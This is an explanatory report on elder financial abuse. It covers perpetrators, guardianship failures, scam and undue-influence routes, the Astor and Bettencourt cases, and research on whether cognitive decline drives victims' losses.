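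Courts can give guardians access to everything an older person owns. GAO has examined guardians repeatedly but has not been able to establish how often they steal. In 2004, it recommended that the federal health department support efforts to compile national data on abuse of older people, both those with guardians and those without. In 2010, it identified hundreds of allegations against guardians in 45 states and the District of Columbia over two decades, but could not determine whether abuse was widespread.

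The 2010 review also examined 20 closed cases in which guardians had improperly obtained $5.4 million from 158 victims, or about $34,000 per victim. Accounting Today reports that in six of the cases, courts had appointed people with criminal convictions or serious financial problems. In 12, the courts had failed in their oversight. The GAO selected these cases, so neither the average loss nor the rate of court failure applies to guardians in general.

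Six years later, GAO's *Elder Abuse* (2016) found that any national estimate was still limited by missing data on how many guardians serve older adults, how many older adults have guardians, and how many cases of abuse occur. Court officials in the six states GAO contacted could not give exact numbers of guardians. But officials and experts told GAO that financial exploitation seemed to be one of the most common types of abuse.

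*Environmental Scan of Guardianship Abuse and Fraud* (Teaster, Wood and colleagues, 2023) estimates that the US has about 1.3 million adult guardianship cases, including those of younger adults with disabilities. By then, courts in at least 14 states could readily count their cases. But none of the state experts could collect figures on confirmed abuse, so even those states could not calculate a rate of confirmed abuse.

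The evidence is also mixed on whether professional or family guardians are more often responsible. Six of the eight cases in the GAO's 2016 review involved professional guardians or their assistant, and two involved family, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *GAO Study Confirms Advisor Concern for Client Elder Abuse*. But some of the people Teaster and colleagues interviewed believed that most of the suspected frauds investigated involved family guardians. The GAO chose its cases as illustrations, and the interviewees were speaking from experience, so neither source is enough to settle the question.

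Teaster and colleagues also reviewed media accounts of exploitation. In these, the perpetrator was more likely to be a relative or carer who was not a guardian, and misuse of a power of attorney was more common. This may only mean that far more older people have relatives and carers than have guardians.

### Strangers

Strangers must first gain access to the victim's money. FinCEN found that when banks could identify the type of scam, it was most often a tech support or romance scam. In a tech support scam, a message on the victim's screen warns of a virus and gives a phone number. The person who answers pretends to work for a well-known computer company, charges for a fake repair and often persuades the victim to grant remote access to the computer. Romance scammers mostly found their victims on dating platforms. According to HousingWire, older people who complained to the FBI in 2025 lost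 $1.04 billion to tech support scams and $584 million to romance and similar confidence scams.

Some of these strangers work alone, but others belong to organisations with hundreds of members. In the CFPB's sample, about half of the stranger suspects operated only from abroad, 37% were in the United States, and 11% worked in both. A large operation can profit even if it fails with nearly everyone it contacts. If it reaches 10,000 people and one in 1,000 loses $8,500, the CFPB's median, it collects $85,000.

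### What the perpetrators have in common

All of these people can reach the victim's money. A daughter knows the PIN, a guardian has a court order, and a scammer persuades the owner to make the payment herself. In most cases the victim also trusts the perpetrator. Relatives usually have that trust already, advisers and lawyers get some of it from their profession, and a romance scammer may spend months earning it. But a thief with a stolen password doesn't need the victim's trust. FinCEN also notes that some victims hand over money because the perpetrator intimidates them.

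Oversight is also usually weak. In the CFPB's sample, suspicious activity lasted 120 days on average, but 197 days when the suspect was a relative and 230 days when a joint account was involved. Weak oversight also benefits advisers who find new jobs after misconduct and guardians whose accounts the court never checks.

Financial dependence on the victim is less universal. It clearly matters in some domestic cases. In one case InsuranceNewsNet reported, people lived in an older man's home, off his pension, and spent the money he had set aside for long-term care. But a salaried adviser or a fraud ring does not need any particular victim's savings. Dependence may help explain why some relatives steal, but it cannot explain elder financial abuse as a whole.

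Perpetrators do not seem to need superior intelligence either. None of these studies tested them, so the evidence is indirect, but the way they took the money suggests that many needed little skill. FinCEN describes the typical theft by someone the victim knows as straightforward. Perpetrators withdrew cash, wrote themselves cheques or paid their own bills, and made little or no effort to hide it. The New York study also supports this, because Peterson and colleagues interviewed only cognitively intact people and still found that relatives were the most common perpetrators. Those victims may have been slower than they once were, but many could probably still reason about as well as the person who robbed them.

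Clever thieves may be missing from this evidence, because a bank is more likely to notice a son who withdraws $900 at a casino than one who slowly restructures his mother's investments in his own favour. Some perpetrators do know more than their victims. Egan and colleagues' explanation for the adviser market depends on this, since a firm that specialises in misconduct needs customers who cannot tell it from an honest one. FinCEN's analyses also link theft to weakness in the victim. In the 2013–2019 filings, institutions frequently described theft victims as having some form of incapacity, such as cognitive decline.

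Skill probably matters most to perpetrators who lack access to the victim's money. A nephew with his aunt's bank card can take her money without persuading her of anything. A stranger has to invent a believable story, answer her doubts and keep her from talking to her family before the payment clears.

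## How can assets leave an owner who still holds legal title?

Money and property leave a living owner by four main routes. She may make the payment herself after someone has deceived or pressured her. A person with authority over her account may spend the money in it. She may sign title away in a deed, a gift or a new will. A court may give control to a guardian who misuses it. On any of these routes, a transfer can pass the relevant formal check by a bank, land registry or court and still be abuse.

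| Route | Typical forms | Check that the transfer passes | What the check leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner pays | Investment, romance, technical-support and impersonation scams | Correct password, card or signature | Whether the story behind the payment is true |
| An authorised person spends | Power of attorney, joint account, shared card | Genuine mandate or correct PIN | Whether the spending benefits the owner |
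| The owner signs title away | Deed, gift, new will, changed beneficiary | Valid signature, witnesses, notary | Whether the decision was really hers |
| A court moves control | Guardianship | Court order | What the guardian does afterwards |

### The owner makes the payment

A stranger only has to convince the owner, who can then pass the bank's security checks for him. For example, a caller posing as the bank's fraud department gets the victim to log in with her password, enter the code the bank has texted her and transfer her savings to an account he controls. The payment goes through because the checks confirm that the customer herself is making it.

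A technical-support scam can continue long after the fake repair. FinCEN describes a follow-up in which the scammer moves money between two of the victim's accounts, so that one balance jumps. He then claims the company refunded her too much and asks her to send back the excess, which is actually her own money.

Romance scams take longer because the scammer builds affection before he asks for anything. His first request may be for a train fare or a hospital bill. FinCEN notes that some of these scams later turn into investment scams. The victim might then put her savings into a fictitious trading platform whose website shows them growing every week. If she tries to withdraw them, the scammer can get her to pay again by demanding a "tax" or an "administrative fee" first.

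Among the scam reports that FinCEN staff read by hand, 22% were account takeovers, 10% technical-support scams, 9% romance scams and 8% impersonation, according to Consumer Finance Monitor, a legal blog. In another 23%, the type was unclear. FinCEN's own summary says that most scam reports mention account takeover, so the 22% may cover only those in which it was the main type. In a takeover, someone else logs in with the owner's correct password, so assets can leave without the owner doing anything.

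Scammers also prefer payment methods that avoid bank staff. According to FinCEN, victims who came into a branch often seemed nervous and struggled to give a consistent reason for the payment, and some were on the phone with a person directing them. A cashier can notice these signs, which a cash machine doesn't record.

### An authorised person spends the money

An owner usually signs a power of attorney as a sensible precaution while she is well. Her agent shows it to the bank, which checks the document and gives him access. After that, his transfers look as legitimate to the bank as hers. He has a legal duty to act for her, but the bank has no practical way to check that he does. If he pays $1,800 to a roofing firm, the bank doesn't know whose roof the firm repaired. The owner can no longer cancel a durable power once she has lost capacity.

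Either holder of a joint account can usually withdraw the whole balance, whoever paid it in. Parents often add a child's name so that the child can pay the bills. If a son later empties the account, the contract with the bank allows it. Whether he has stolen anything depends on what his mother intended when she added him, which the bank's forms may not record.

A French case shows how uncertain the legal answer can be. *Cass. crim. 13 janvier 2016 n° 14-87.045* (2016), a ruling by the Cour de cassation, France's highest ordinary court, concerned a woman who had repeatedly withdrawn large sums from a joint account that only the other holder had paid into. A criminal court acquitted her of abusing that person's weakness, but an appeal court in Agen ordered her to pay damages because she had kept most of the money. The Cour de cassation upheld the damages but said the Agen judges had been wrong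 to describe her conduct as the crime of which she had been acquitted.

Some relatives and carers can take money with only the owner's card, chequebook or online password. FinCEN found that others got the owner to sign a cheque or escorted her to the bank to withdraw cash at the counter.

### The owner signs title away

An owner who signs over a deed gives up legal title as well as control. A nephew might tell his aunt that putting the house in his name will spare the family a lot of legal trouble later. She signs in front of a notary, the land registry records the change, and he can sell the house or borrow against it. An American notary mainly checks who is signing and whether she appears willing, and does not normally ask what the house is worth or who suggested the transfer. The aunt goes on living there, so she may not understand what she signed until a buyer or lender turns up.

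A new will deprives the relatives or charities who would otherwise have inherited, but it takes nothing from the owner while she is alive, and she can change it back as long as she has the capacity to make a will. Loss estimates based on reports from living victims will therefore miss most of this harm. Pensions and life insurance are even easier to redirect because they often pass to whoever is named on a beneficiary form, outside the will and without the witnesses a will requires.

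### A court moves control to a guardian

Guardianship begins when a relative, a hospital or a public agency tells a court that someone can no longer manage their own affairs. The judge considers medical evidence, holds a hearing and, if persuaded, appoints a guardian. The owner keeps title to her house and savings, but in many places she loses the legal power to spend or sell them. The guardian collects her assets, pays her bills, takes a fee from her estate and usually sends the court regular accounts.

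A dishonest guardian can overbill for his hours or sell the owner's house cheaply to a friend. The bank has to honour the court order appointing him, and any complaint from the owner comes from someone a judge has found incapable. Her protection depends heavily on the court reading his accounts, and the GAO's closed cases show that this oversight can fail.

Guardianship is also one of the main ways to stop the other kinds of abuse, since a guardian can cancel a power of attorney or block a scammer's payments. But a dishonest guardian can use the same powers to take the owner's assets, so the protection depends on who is appointed.

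### How undue influence builds up

Undue influence often develops gradually, although the steps can come in any order. It may start with isolation, as when a son moves in, answers the phone, tells callers his mother is resting, and drives her to every appointment. He also does the shopping and sorts her pills, so if they quarrel, she could lose the help she needs to stay at home.

He can then control what she knows. He opens the post, reads her only the letters he chooses, and tells her that her daughter is only after the house. She has few other visitors, so she has nobody to check this with.

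He may start by borrowing $200, then ask for a car repair, then a monthly allowance, then his name on the account. Each request is only a little bigger than the last. If she refused one, she would risk an argument and perhaps have to admit that agreeing to the earlier ones was a mistake. By the time he brings up the house, saying yes has become a habit. A romance scammer can do much the same from another country by asking the victim to keep the relationship secret from her family.

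None of these signs proves abuse. A devoted daughter who moves in to nurse her mother through Parkinson's disease will also end up in charge of her mother's phone, medication and post.

### The legal tests

Courts rarely have direct evidence of what someone said to an owner in private, so they infer undue influence from the circumstances. They treat this separately from mental capacity, which concerns whether the owner could understand what she was doing. An owner can understand a deed and still sign it only because her carer has worn her down.

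English courts may presume undue influence over a gift made during life, but not over a will. In *Royal Bank of Scotland v Etridge* (2001), the House of Lords explained when the presumption applies. The giver must have placed trust and confidence in the recipient, and the transaction must call for an explanation, as a gift of the family home might but a £20 birthday present does not. The recipient must then show that the giver decided freely, often by proving that the giver had independent advice. A disappointed relative who challenges a will has to prove coercion.

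Many American states do allow a presumption of undue influence for wills. It typically arises when someone the owner trusted helped arrange the will and benefited substantially from it. California's statute defines undue influence as excessive persuasion that overcomes a person's free will and leads to an unfair result. Courts there consider the victim's vulnerability, the influencer's apparent authority, the tactics used and the fairness of the outcome. An unfair outcome is not enough by itself, because people are entitled to make lopsided wills.

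France treats serious cases as a crime called *abus de faiblesse*, or abuse of weakness. In cases like these, prosecutors must show that the victim was particularly vulnerable, that this was obvious or the accused knew it, and that he led her into an act that seriously harmed her.

### Brooke Astor

Brooke Astor was a New York philanthropist who inherited millions from her husband in 1959 and died in 2007, aged 105. Her son, Anthony Marshall, managed her finances from 1978 until 2006. Clark (2013) set out the facts of the case for a New York appeals court in *People v Marshall*. In the timeline, the residuary estate is what remains after a will's specific gifts, and a codicil is an amendment to a will.

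| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late 2000 | Astor receives a diagnosis of mild Alzheimer's disease |
| February 2001 | A new will puts her whole residuary estate in a trust that will pay Marshall 5% of its value each year |
| April 2001 | A doctor finds dementia of moderate severity |
| November 2001 | A codicil raises Marshall's share to 7% a year |
| December 2003 | A codicil lets him choose which charities receive 49% of her late husband's trust |
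| January 2004 | A codicil leaves him the residuary estate outright, with nothing reserved for charity |
| March 2004 | A codicil moves millions more away from her favourite charities and increases the fees of a lawyer, Francis Morrissey |

The will's terms became more favourable to Marshall while his mother's mind was failing. Between September 2003 and March 2004, the period of the last three codicils, she had about 68 episodes of confusion and 46 of paranoia.

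Marshall also took money while she was alive. Prosecutors presented evidence that in 2005 he used her power of attorney to take more than $2 million. He gave himself a retroactive pay rise and used her money to buy a 55-foot yacht, pay its captain and cover the costs of his wife's property in Maine.

Marshall argued that the law at the time let an agent make unlimited gifts to himself, whether or not they served the owner. But in 2006 New York's highest court had reversed the decision he relied on. In any case, the most serious charge concerned a rise in his pay, so prosecutors had to prove only that the rise was not in good faith and went against his mother's interests.

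In 2009 a jury convicted Marshall of grand larceny and of a scheme to defraud his mother, and convicted Morrissey of taking part in the scheme and forging her signature on the March 2004 codicil. The judge sentenced each to one to three years in prison. The appeals court upheld nearly all the convictions in 2013, and ABA Journal reports that Morrissey had been disbarred.

Newsday put Astor's fortune at $200 million, so the $2 million taken in 2005 was about 1% of it. That is roughly eight times the highest national drain rate estimated earlier, but less than an ordinary year's return. The changes to her will did not make Astor herself any poorer, but International Business Times' *Brooke Astor’s Son Anthony Marshall Facing Prison Time for Extorting Millions* said they were worth tens of millions of dollars to Marshall, which would be at least a tenth of her fortune.

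### Liliane Bettencourt

Liliane Bettencourt inherited the L'Oréal cosmetics fortune. François-Marie Banier, a celebrity photographer, befriended her in the 1980s. She began making large gifts to him at the end of the 1990s, according to *Giesbert et autres c. France*, a European Court of Human Rights case about press coverage of the affair. The gifts included cash, paintings and life insurance policies. She also made him her sole heir for a time, although she had already given her L'Oréal stake to her daughter.

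Estimates of the total in Liliane Bettencourt's case vary. Deléan, a reporter for the French news site Mediapart, put it at up to €414 million over about 20 years. Bettencourt's daughter, Françoise Bettencourt Meyers, claimed more than €1 billion in her lawsuit, according to Fox Business' *Liliane Bettencourt, Heiress to L'Oréal Fortune, Dies*.

Bettencourt and Banier were close. In a 2008 letter quoted by Business Insider, she told him that she felt like both a mother and a lover to him. Her daughter said he was trying to separate Bettencourt from the family to profit from her. The Independent's *Liliane Bettencourt* (2015) reported evidence at the trial that he had once tried to persuade Bettencourt to adopt him.

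Bettencourt Meyers filed a criminal complaint in December 2007. Her mother insisted that she was in perfect health and fought the attempt to place her under guardianship. But her butler had secretly recorded her conversations, and Fox Business reports that she sounded confused in them and could not remember making Banier her heir or giving him an island in the Seychelles. In 2011 a court ruled that dementia had left her unable to manage her fortune, and made her daughter and two grandsons her guardians. Nothing suggests that they misused this role, but the order gave the people who stood to inherit the family fortune control of it over the owner's objection.

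A court in Bordeaux convicted Banier and seven others in May 2015. FashionNetwork's *L'Oreal* (2015) reports that the presiding judge found Banier had a "moral and psychological hold" over Bettencourt. The court sentenced him to three years in prison, with six months suspended, fined him €350,000 and ordered him to pay €158 million in damages.

Banier kept most of that money on appeal. In August 2016 the appeal court upheld his conviction but replaced the prison term with a four-year suspended sentence, raised the fine to €375,000 and cancelled the damages. Le Point's *Bettencourt affair* (2016) quotes his lawyer as saying that a 2010 settlement allowed him to keep his millions. But according to The Independent, he had returned a reported €500 million in money and property before the trial. That is more than some estimates of all the gifts combined, probably because the figures value the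 insurance policies and other property differently.

The gifts were small relative to Bettencourt's fortune, which Forbes estimated at €33 billion in 2017, according to Mediapart. Gifts of €414 million would be about 1.3% of that, and gifts of €1 billion would be 3%. Spread over 20 years, the €414 million comes to roughly 0.06% a year, which is within the range of the national drain rates.

These percentages are probably too low, because her fortune was smaller when she made many of the gifts. Most of it was also in L'Oréal shares that she could no longer give away, so Banier received a much larger fraction of what she still controlled.

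### What the professionals prevented

Both women could afford excellent advice, but their advisers protected them poorly. Some of Astor's advisers were cautious. When Marshall asked whether his mother was still competent to make a will, her doctor replied that diminished capacity did not mean she was unable to make decisions, but he would not vouch for her legal competence. Marshall pressured her longtime lawyer during 2003, and the lawyer supervised the December codicil.

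He then lost his job. According to Clark, Morrissey helped arrange the dismissal and found a replacement, and Marshall hired the new lawyer using his mother's power of attorney. Astor had never met the new lawyer, and she signed the January codicil after 20 minutes with him. Two members of her household staff then signed the March codicil, which carried a forged signature, to attest that she was competent. An adviser can protect an owner only while the owner chooses the adviser, and by 2004 Marshall was choosing for Astor.

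In Bettencourt's case, the trial court found that several of the professionals were themselves exploiting her. It convicted eight people, including a notary and both men who had managed her fortune, Patrice de Maistre and his successor Pascal Wilhelm. De Maistre had received €12 million from her in cash and donations. The court also fined a businessman, Stéphane Courbit, for obtaining €143 million of her money as an investment in his company, according to DW. The appeal court later acquitted the notary, reduced Wilhelm's sentence to 12 months, fully suspended, and ordered Wilhelm to pay €3 million.

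Most of the people who raised the alarm were relatives and staff. Astor's grandson Philip asked a court to appoint a guardian for her in 2006. Bettencourt's daughter went to the prosecutors, and the butler made his recordings because he was worried about Bettencourt's state of mind. These two cases cannot show how advisers usually behave, since newspapers rarely report on a lawyer who talks a client out of a bad gift.

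Bettencourt's earlier transfer of her L'Oréal stake to her daughter probably protected more money than any adviser did. Bettencourt no longer owned the shares, so she could not give them to Banier even if he charmed her into wanting to.

### Losses that break no clear law

The extra 1% fund fee mentioned earlier would cost a retired teacher with $500,000 invested about $193,000 over 20 years. If her investments earned 4% a year after inflation and before the fee, she would end up with about $903,000 instead of $1,096,000. She would have agreed to the fee in writing, and every statement would list it.

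An owner can also lose money by overpaying for services. If a carer charges $35 an hour for work that others nearby do for $25, at 30 hours a week the owner pays an extra $15,600 a year. She may think it's worth the money because she likes this carer. She may also not know what other people pay, or be afraid of losing the carer.

Loans to relatives often gradually become gifts without anyone deciding that they should. A father might lend his son $40,000 "until the business picks up", with nothing in writing. The son may always intend to repay it, but the father doesn't want to spoil Christmas by mentioning it, and after some years the law may no longer let him sue.

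The Astor ruling shows how small the difference between such arrangements and theft can be. The appeals court upheld Marshall's conviction for the pay rise but threw out a larceny conviction over his mother's social secretary, who had also worked for his theatre company while Astor paid her salary. Clark pointed out that Astor had supported her son's theatre ventures and that nobody had shown the secretary neglected her other duties. Marshall had used his mother's money for himself in both instances, but there was evidence that Astor might have approved of the secretary's work for him.

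People disagree most about owners who say they are happy to give. Banier told the trial court that Bettencourt enjoyed giving, and in 2010 she said, "If I am exploited, it's because I let myself be exploited." A serious argument for taking her at her word is that adults are allowed to spend their money foolishly, and a court that overrules an old woman's generosity because it looks excessive takes away her control just as a swindler does. It would also be odd to let a 40-year-old give a fortune to a friend but forbid an 85-year-old to do the same.

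The argument against her consent is that she could not remember some of her largest gifts. A general wish to be generous is weak evidence that a giver consented to a particular transfer if she does not know she made it. A medical report dated her dementia to 2006, and prosecutors thought she had probably been impaired since 2003, but the gifts to Banier had begun years earlier. The defence denied there was clear medical evidence of weakness at the time of the alleged offences. If her mind was sound when the friendship and the gifts began, she may have wanted Banier to have at least some of what he received.

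## Does weaker cognition cause the losses?

Weaker cognition probably causes some of the losses, but it seems to explain only a modest part of who becomes a victim. Older people with lower test scores give riskier answers to questionnaires about scams, and people whose memory is failing are more likely to miss payments and lose savings. But earlier cognitive scores do little to predict who reports having suffered fraud in studies that follow thousands of older people.

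A convincing test would measure people's cognitive ability before anyone took their money, confirm the loss without relying on the victim's memory, and account for how often each person encountered a thief. No study seems to have done all of this, so any answer has to combine several kinds of evidence with different weaknesses.

### Scam questionnaires and later dementia

Much of the research comes from the Rush Memory and Aging Project, which recruits older people around Chicago, tests their thinking every year and asks them to donate their brains for research. Rush University's *Scam Susceptibility May Be Early Sign of Dementia* describes a study of 935 participants who did not have dementia at the start. They answered five questions on matters such as their willingness to listen to sales pitches and whether they knew that older people are at risk of fraud.

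Over about six years, 152 participants developed Alzheimer's dementia. People with low scam awareness at the start had twice the risk of those with high awareness. Ji and Shroff (2019), in *Poor scam awareness may be associated with increased risk of dementia*, put the increase in risk at 56% for each extra point on the scale, and HealthDay (2019) gave 47% for mild cognitive impairment. The researchers examined the brains of 264 participants who died and found more Alzheimer's-type changes in those who had been less aware of scams.

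In *Scam susceptibility is associated with a markedly accelerated onset of Alzheimer's disease*, Boyle, Wang and colleagues (2025) extended the work to 1,092 people with an average age of 81, 188 of whom developed Alzheimer's dementia. They estimated that highly susceptible people develop it at an average age of 90.9, compared with 98.2 for people with low susceptibility. The seven-year gap is a statistical model's estimate, because most participants had not developed dementia by the end of the study. The association also held among the 770 participants with no measurable impairment at the start.

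In these studies, susceptibility to scams preceded diagnosed impairment. Boyle and colleagues think early Alzheimer's disease damages judgment, including the ability to detect a liar's intentions, before it causes obvious problems on cognitive tests. If they are right, some victims who seem cognitively intact are already in decline. That would strengthen the case that cognition matters, but it would make ordinary test scores a poor guide to who is at risk.

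The questionnaire does not measure losses, however. It includes questions about whether people answer the phone without knowing who is calling, stay on the line with strangers and listen to telemarketers. Someone could do all of these without losing any money. Boyle and colleagues found that the link with dementia remained when they allowed for loneliness and several other traits, but they did not test whether people with high scores went on to lose money.

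Overall cognition also explains little of the variation in people's answers. Its correlation with susceptibility in the 2025 study was −0.27, so it accounted for about 7% of the variation. *Susceptibility to Scams in Older Black and White Adults* found that each extra year of age went with a susceptibility score 0.026 points higher, or 0.016 points higher after adjusting for cognition. Cognition could therefore account for roughly 38% of the link with age in that sample. Black participants also gave less susceptible answers than White participants of the same age, education and cognition, a difference equivalent to being 16 years younger. Wariness learned from experience may therefore matter as much as ability.

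Brain injuries provide more direct evidence of cause. *Exploring the Risks and Consequences of Elder Fraud Victimization* (DeLiema, Deevy and colleagues, 2018) describes a 2012 study by Asp and colleagues of people with damage to a part of the prefrontal cortex that helps people judge whether information is true. These people were more inclined to believe misleading advertisements. This suggests that losing a specific brain function can make someone more credulous, though believing an advertisement is different from giving money to a swindler. Other researchers scanned the brains of fraud victims and found thinner cortex in regions that process emotional and social information. Because the scans took place months or years after the exploitation, nobody knows whether the thinning came first.

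### What people do in simulated scams

In a simulated scam, researchers can observe what people do instead of asking them. *Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams* describes one run in late 2021 on 644 members of the Rush project, whose average age was nearly 86. The participants did not know the scam was simulated, and an ethics board had approved the deception. They received letters, and in some cases emails, from an invented "US Retirement Protection Task Force" about suspicious activity on a file linked to their Social Security and Medicare benefits. A live agent also phoned them and asked them to confirm their details.

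More than two thirds of the participants never spoke to the agent. Another 97 spoke to the agent but were suspicious and gave no information. The remaining 106, or 16.4%, went along with the call without suspicion or gave out personal information, which the researchers called conversion. About 12% of all participants shared personal information, and nearly 5% gave the last four digits of their Social Security number.

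Nobody asked for money, and a participant could count as converted just by confirming that she had not changed her address. The 16.4% is therefore not the share a real scammer would have robbed. But a real scammer would have used a real agency's name, which might have fooled more people.

The suspicious participants had the highest average cognition, and only four of them had dementia. But in the published counts, people with dementia were hardly more likely than others to convert.

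| | With dementia | Without dementia |
|---|---|---|
| People approached | 82 | 562 |
| Spoke to the agent | 19 (23%) | 184 (33%) |
| Converted, as a share of those who spoke | 79% | 49% |
| Converted, as a share of everyone approached | 18% | 16% |

People with dementia who spoke to the agent were much more likely to cooperate. But fewer of them spoke to the agent, perhaps because they had stopped answering the phone or because someone else dealt with their calls. These two differences nearly cancelled out. The 79% is rough because it comes from only 19 people. Still, the pattern may help explain why surveys find so little connection between cognition and fraud, since dementia can make a person both easier to deceive and harder to reach.

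When the researchers left out the people with dementia, the differences in cognition and financial literacy were no longer statistically significant. The converted group still had the lowest scam awareness. Loneliness and trust in other people did not differ between the groups.

Pehlivanoglu, Shoenfelt and colleagues (2024), in *Phishing vulnerability compounded by older age, apolipoprotein E e4 genotype*, tested a much wider range of ages. Over 30 days, they sent 60 fake phishing emails to the personal inboxes of 182 adults aged 18 to 90, who did not know the researchers had sent them. They recorded whether each person opened an email, clicked on a link or submitted information at least once. Older participants were more susceptible, and they were also worse at telling phishing emails from safe ones in a laboratory test. In a similar 21-day experiment by Lin, Capecci and colleagues (2019),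 43% of 158 participants clicked on at least one link, and older women were the most susceptible.

Age predicted the 2024 results much better than cognition did. All the participants over 55 had passed a screening test for cognitive impairment, and most of the abilities measured, including reasoning and processing speed, did not predict the results. Working memory, the ability to hold information in mind and use it, was an exception only among older carriers of APOE4, a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease. In that group, poorer working memory was associated with worse results.

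Only 46 participants of any age carried APOE4, and the researchers tried seven cognitive measures, so the result could be due to chance. But it appeared in both the inbox and the laboratory. If it is real, it fits the Rush team's idea that early disease affects judgment before doctors can diagnose it. The age effect might partly reflect how familiar people are with online tricks, although the researchers allowed for computer knowledge.

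### Who goes on to report fraud

No one lost money in the simulated scams. The Health and Retirement Study, the US panel described earlier, has data on real fraud as well as earlier test scores for many of the same people. DeLiema and colleagues used questionnaires that 11,461 panel members completed between 2008 and 2012. Each questionnaire covered fraud in the previous five years, so they took measurements of traits that change over time, such as cognition and wealth, from a survey six years earlier, before any of that fraud.

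No trait reliably predicted fraud in all three rounds of the survey. In the pooled data, people who were younger, male, better educated or depressed reported fraud more often. Cognition was not clearly linked to reporting fraud.

Even the education result is doubtful. The Michigan research centre that published an earlier version of the study by DeLiema and colleagues said in its summary that better-educated people were less likely to report fraud. *Psychosocial characteristics of victims of special fraud among Japanese older adults* describes two other analyses of the same panel. Both linked fraud to depression, but one linked it to more education and the other to less.

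The failure to find an effect of cognition is not strong evidence that there is none. A score from six years ago is a poor measure of someone who began to decline last year. The questionnaires also excluded people who were too impaired to answer for themselves. And to report a fraud, a victim has to realise that the caller was not from the bank and then remember the call. In the Rush experiment, 12.6% of the suspicious participants said they had been victims of fraud in the past, compared with 6.7% of those who converted. The difference was not statistically significant. If it is real, sharper people may be better at recognising fraud, or a past loss may have taught the suspicious participants to be careful.

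In 2016, DeLiema's team asked members of the panel about particular schemes, but these more specific questions did not produce a clearer link. *Financial Fraud among Older Americans* reports that people with more wealth outside their homes were more likely to suffer investment fraud, while people with less housing wealth or with symptoms of depression were more likely to pay for a fake prize. Financial literacy predicted neither. But among the 1,220 people in the analysis, only about 60 reported investment fraud and 54 a prize scam, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

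An early version of that analysis, a 2017 working paper by DeLiema, Deevy and colleagues, even suggested that ability can increase a person's risk. People with higher cognitive scores were more likely to invest after a sales meeting that offered a free meal. The average probability of doing so was 2.7%, and each extra point on the test raised it by 0.15 percentage points. Scores typically differed by about four points between people. Some of those investments may have been sound. But a capable retiree who manages her own savings is more likely to go to such a meeting than someone who has handed her finances to her daughter.

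How vulnerable people feel in money matters may predict fraud better than their age does. Leguizamon and colleagues followed 304 panel members who had answered six questions in 2018 about how aware and how vulnerable they felt in money matters. In 2022, 12.5% of the most vulnerable group reported a fraud, compared with 1.9% of the least vulnerable group. Age, education and income made no significant difference.

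That result is based on only 19 cases of fraud, among people whose average age was 62. The researchers also left cognition out of their model, so a high score might equally reflect failing cognitive ability, loneliness, or a realistic view of one's own finances.

### Younger victims and capable victims

In surveys, fraud does not become much more common with age, although it should if weak cognition were the main cause. DeLiema and colleagues cite a Federal Trade Commission survey in which 14.3% of people aged 45 to 54 reported fraud in the past year, compared with 7.3% of those aged 65 to 74 and 6.5% of those aged 75 and over. The 2017 crime survey described earlier found almost no difference between older and younger adults. Yang, Zhang and Yu (2024) note in *Age differences in trust and fraud* that researchers do not agree on whether older people are more likely to be victims.

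Differences in exposure could explain why the surveys and the phishing experiment disagree. Suppose a 50-year-old encounters 20 scams a year and has a 0.7% chance of falling for each one, while an 80-year-old encounters five and has a 1.4% chance each time. The 80-year-old is twice as easy to deceive, but her yearly risk is about 7%, compared with about 13% for the 50-year-old. In the phishing experiment, everyone received the same number of emails, so the older participants did not have the advantage of encountering fewer scams.

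Surveys that exclude impaired people show that many victims also have no known impairment. In *The Role of Cognition, Personality, and Trust in Fraud Victimization*, Judges, Gallant and colleagues (2017) surveyed 151 people aged 60 to 90 in Ontario who had no diagnosed impairment and managed their own money. Victims rated their own cognitive abilities lower than non-victims did. But recently falling for a scam may lower people's opinion of their own abilities, so the ratings don't show whether that low opinion came before or after the fraud.

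Ueno, Daiku and colleagues (2021) found in *Mild Cognitive Decline Is a Risk Factor for Scam Vulnerability* that, among the older people with cognitive decline in their study, those with better cognition were more vulnerable to scams. This may be because people in the early stages of decline still answer the phone and control their bank accounts, while people in the later stages may do neither.

The evidence on other causes is also mixed. *Examining Health and Wealth Correlates of Perceived Financial Vulnerability* lists depression, poor physical health, difficulty with daily activities and unmet social needs among the factors that earlier studies linked to exploitation. The link with depression is the most consistent, and *The psychology of the internet fraud victimization of older adults*, a review, treats mental health as the most powerful psychological factor in online fraud. But loneliness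 and trust made no difference in the Rush experiment, and Judges and colleagues also found no difference in trust. Low social integration did not predict fraud in the 2016 panel questions.

Dependence probably matters more for theft by people the victim knows, since helpers often get access to her money, and dementia is one of the main reasons people need help. So an impaired owner may lose money because her condition gives other people access to it, even if nobody outwits her. A study that simply compared impaired and unimpaired people would count this as an effect of cognition.

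Nearly all the studies that measure cognition are about theft by strangers. The evidence on theft by relatives and carers is mainly bank reports that mention the victim's incapacity, and those reports do not show how many equally impaired people had nothing stolen.

### What happens to household wealth

Wealth records include losses that the owner never noticed. Mazzonna and Peracchi (2024), in *Are Older People Aware of Their Cognitive Decline?*, found that older people tend to underestimate their own decline. In an earlier version of the paper, they found that people who had declined severely without realising it were more likely to lose wealth than people who were aware of their decline or had not declined severely. The losses came mainly from financial assets and mostly affected wealthier people who had been active in the stock market.

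Awareness could protect wealth because a man who knows he is losing track of his investments can sell the complicated ones or ask his wife to take over. But loss of insight is also a common symptom of dementia, so the unaware people may just have been more seriously ill. Some might also have spent the money deliberately, although Mazzonna and Peracchi argue that bad financial decisions are a better explanation.

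Credit records show that people with dementia are more likely to miss payments years before they are diagnosed. In *Financial Presentation of Alzheimer Disease and Related Dementias* (2021), Nicholas, Langa and colleagues linked credit reports to the Medicare records of 81,364 people who lived alone. Six years before diagnosis, 7.7% of those who would develop dementia were missing payments, compared with 7.3% of similar people who did not develop it. Just after diagnosis, the figures were 7.9% and 6.9%, so the gap had grown from four people per 1,000 to ten. Most people with dementia kept paying their bills, even without a spouse to help them.

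The Federal Reserve Bank of New York published a similar study in 2024, *The Financial Consequences of Undiagnosed Memory Disorders*. Credit scores began to weaken and late payments to rise about five years before diagnosis. In the last year before diagnosis, people were about 34% more likely to be behind on a credit card, and 17% more likely on a mortgage, than before the disorder began to affect their finances.

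A missed credit card payment is usually the owner's mistake, and it costs her a fee and some interest. But a son who drains her account or hides her post could also cause one, and her credit report would look the same. Changes in total wealth are just as hard to interpret. A $50,000 fall in savings might come from a badly timed share sale, an adviser's charges, a gift to a grandson or a fake trading platform.

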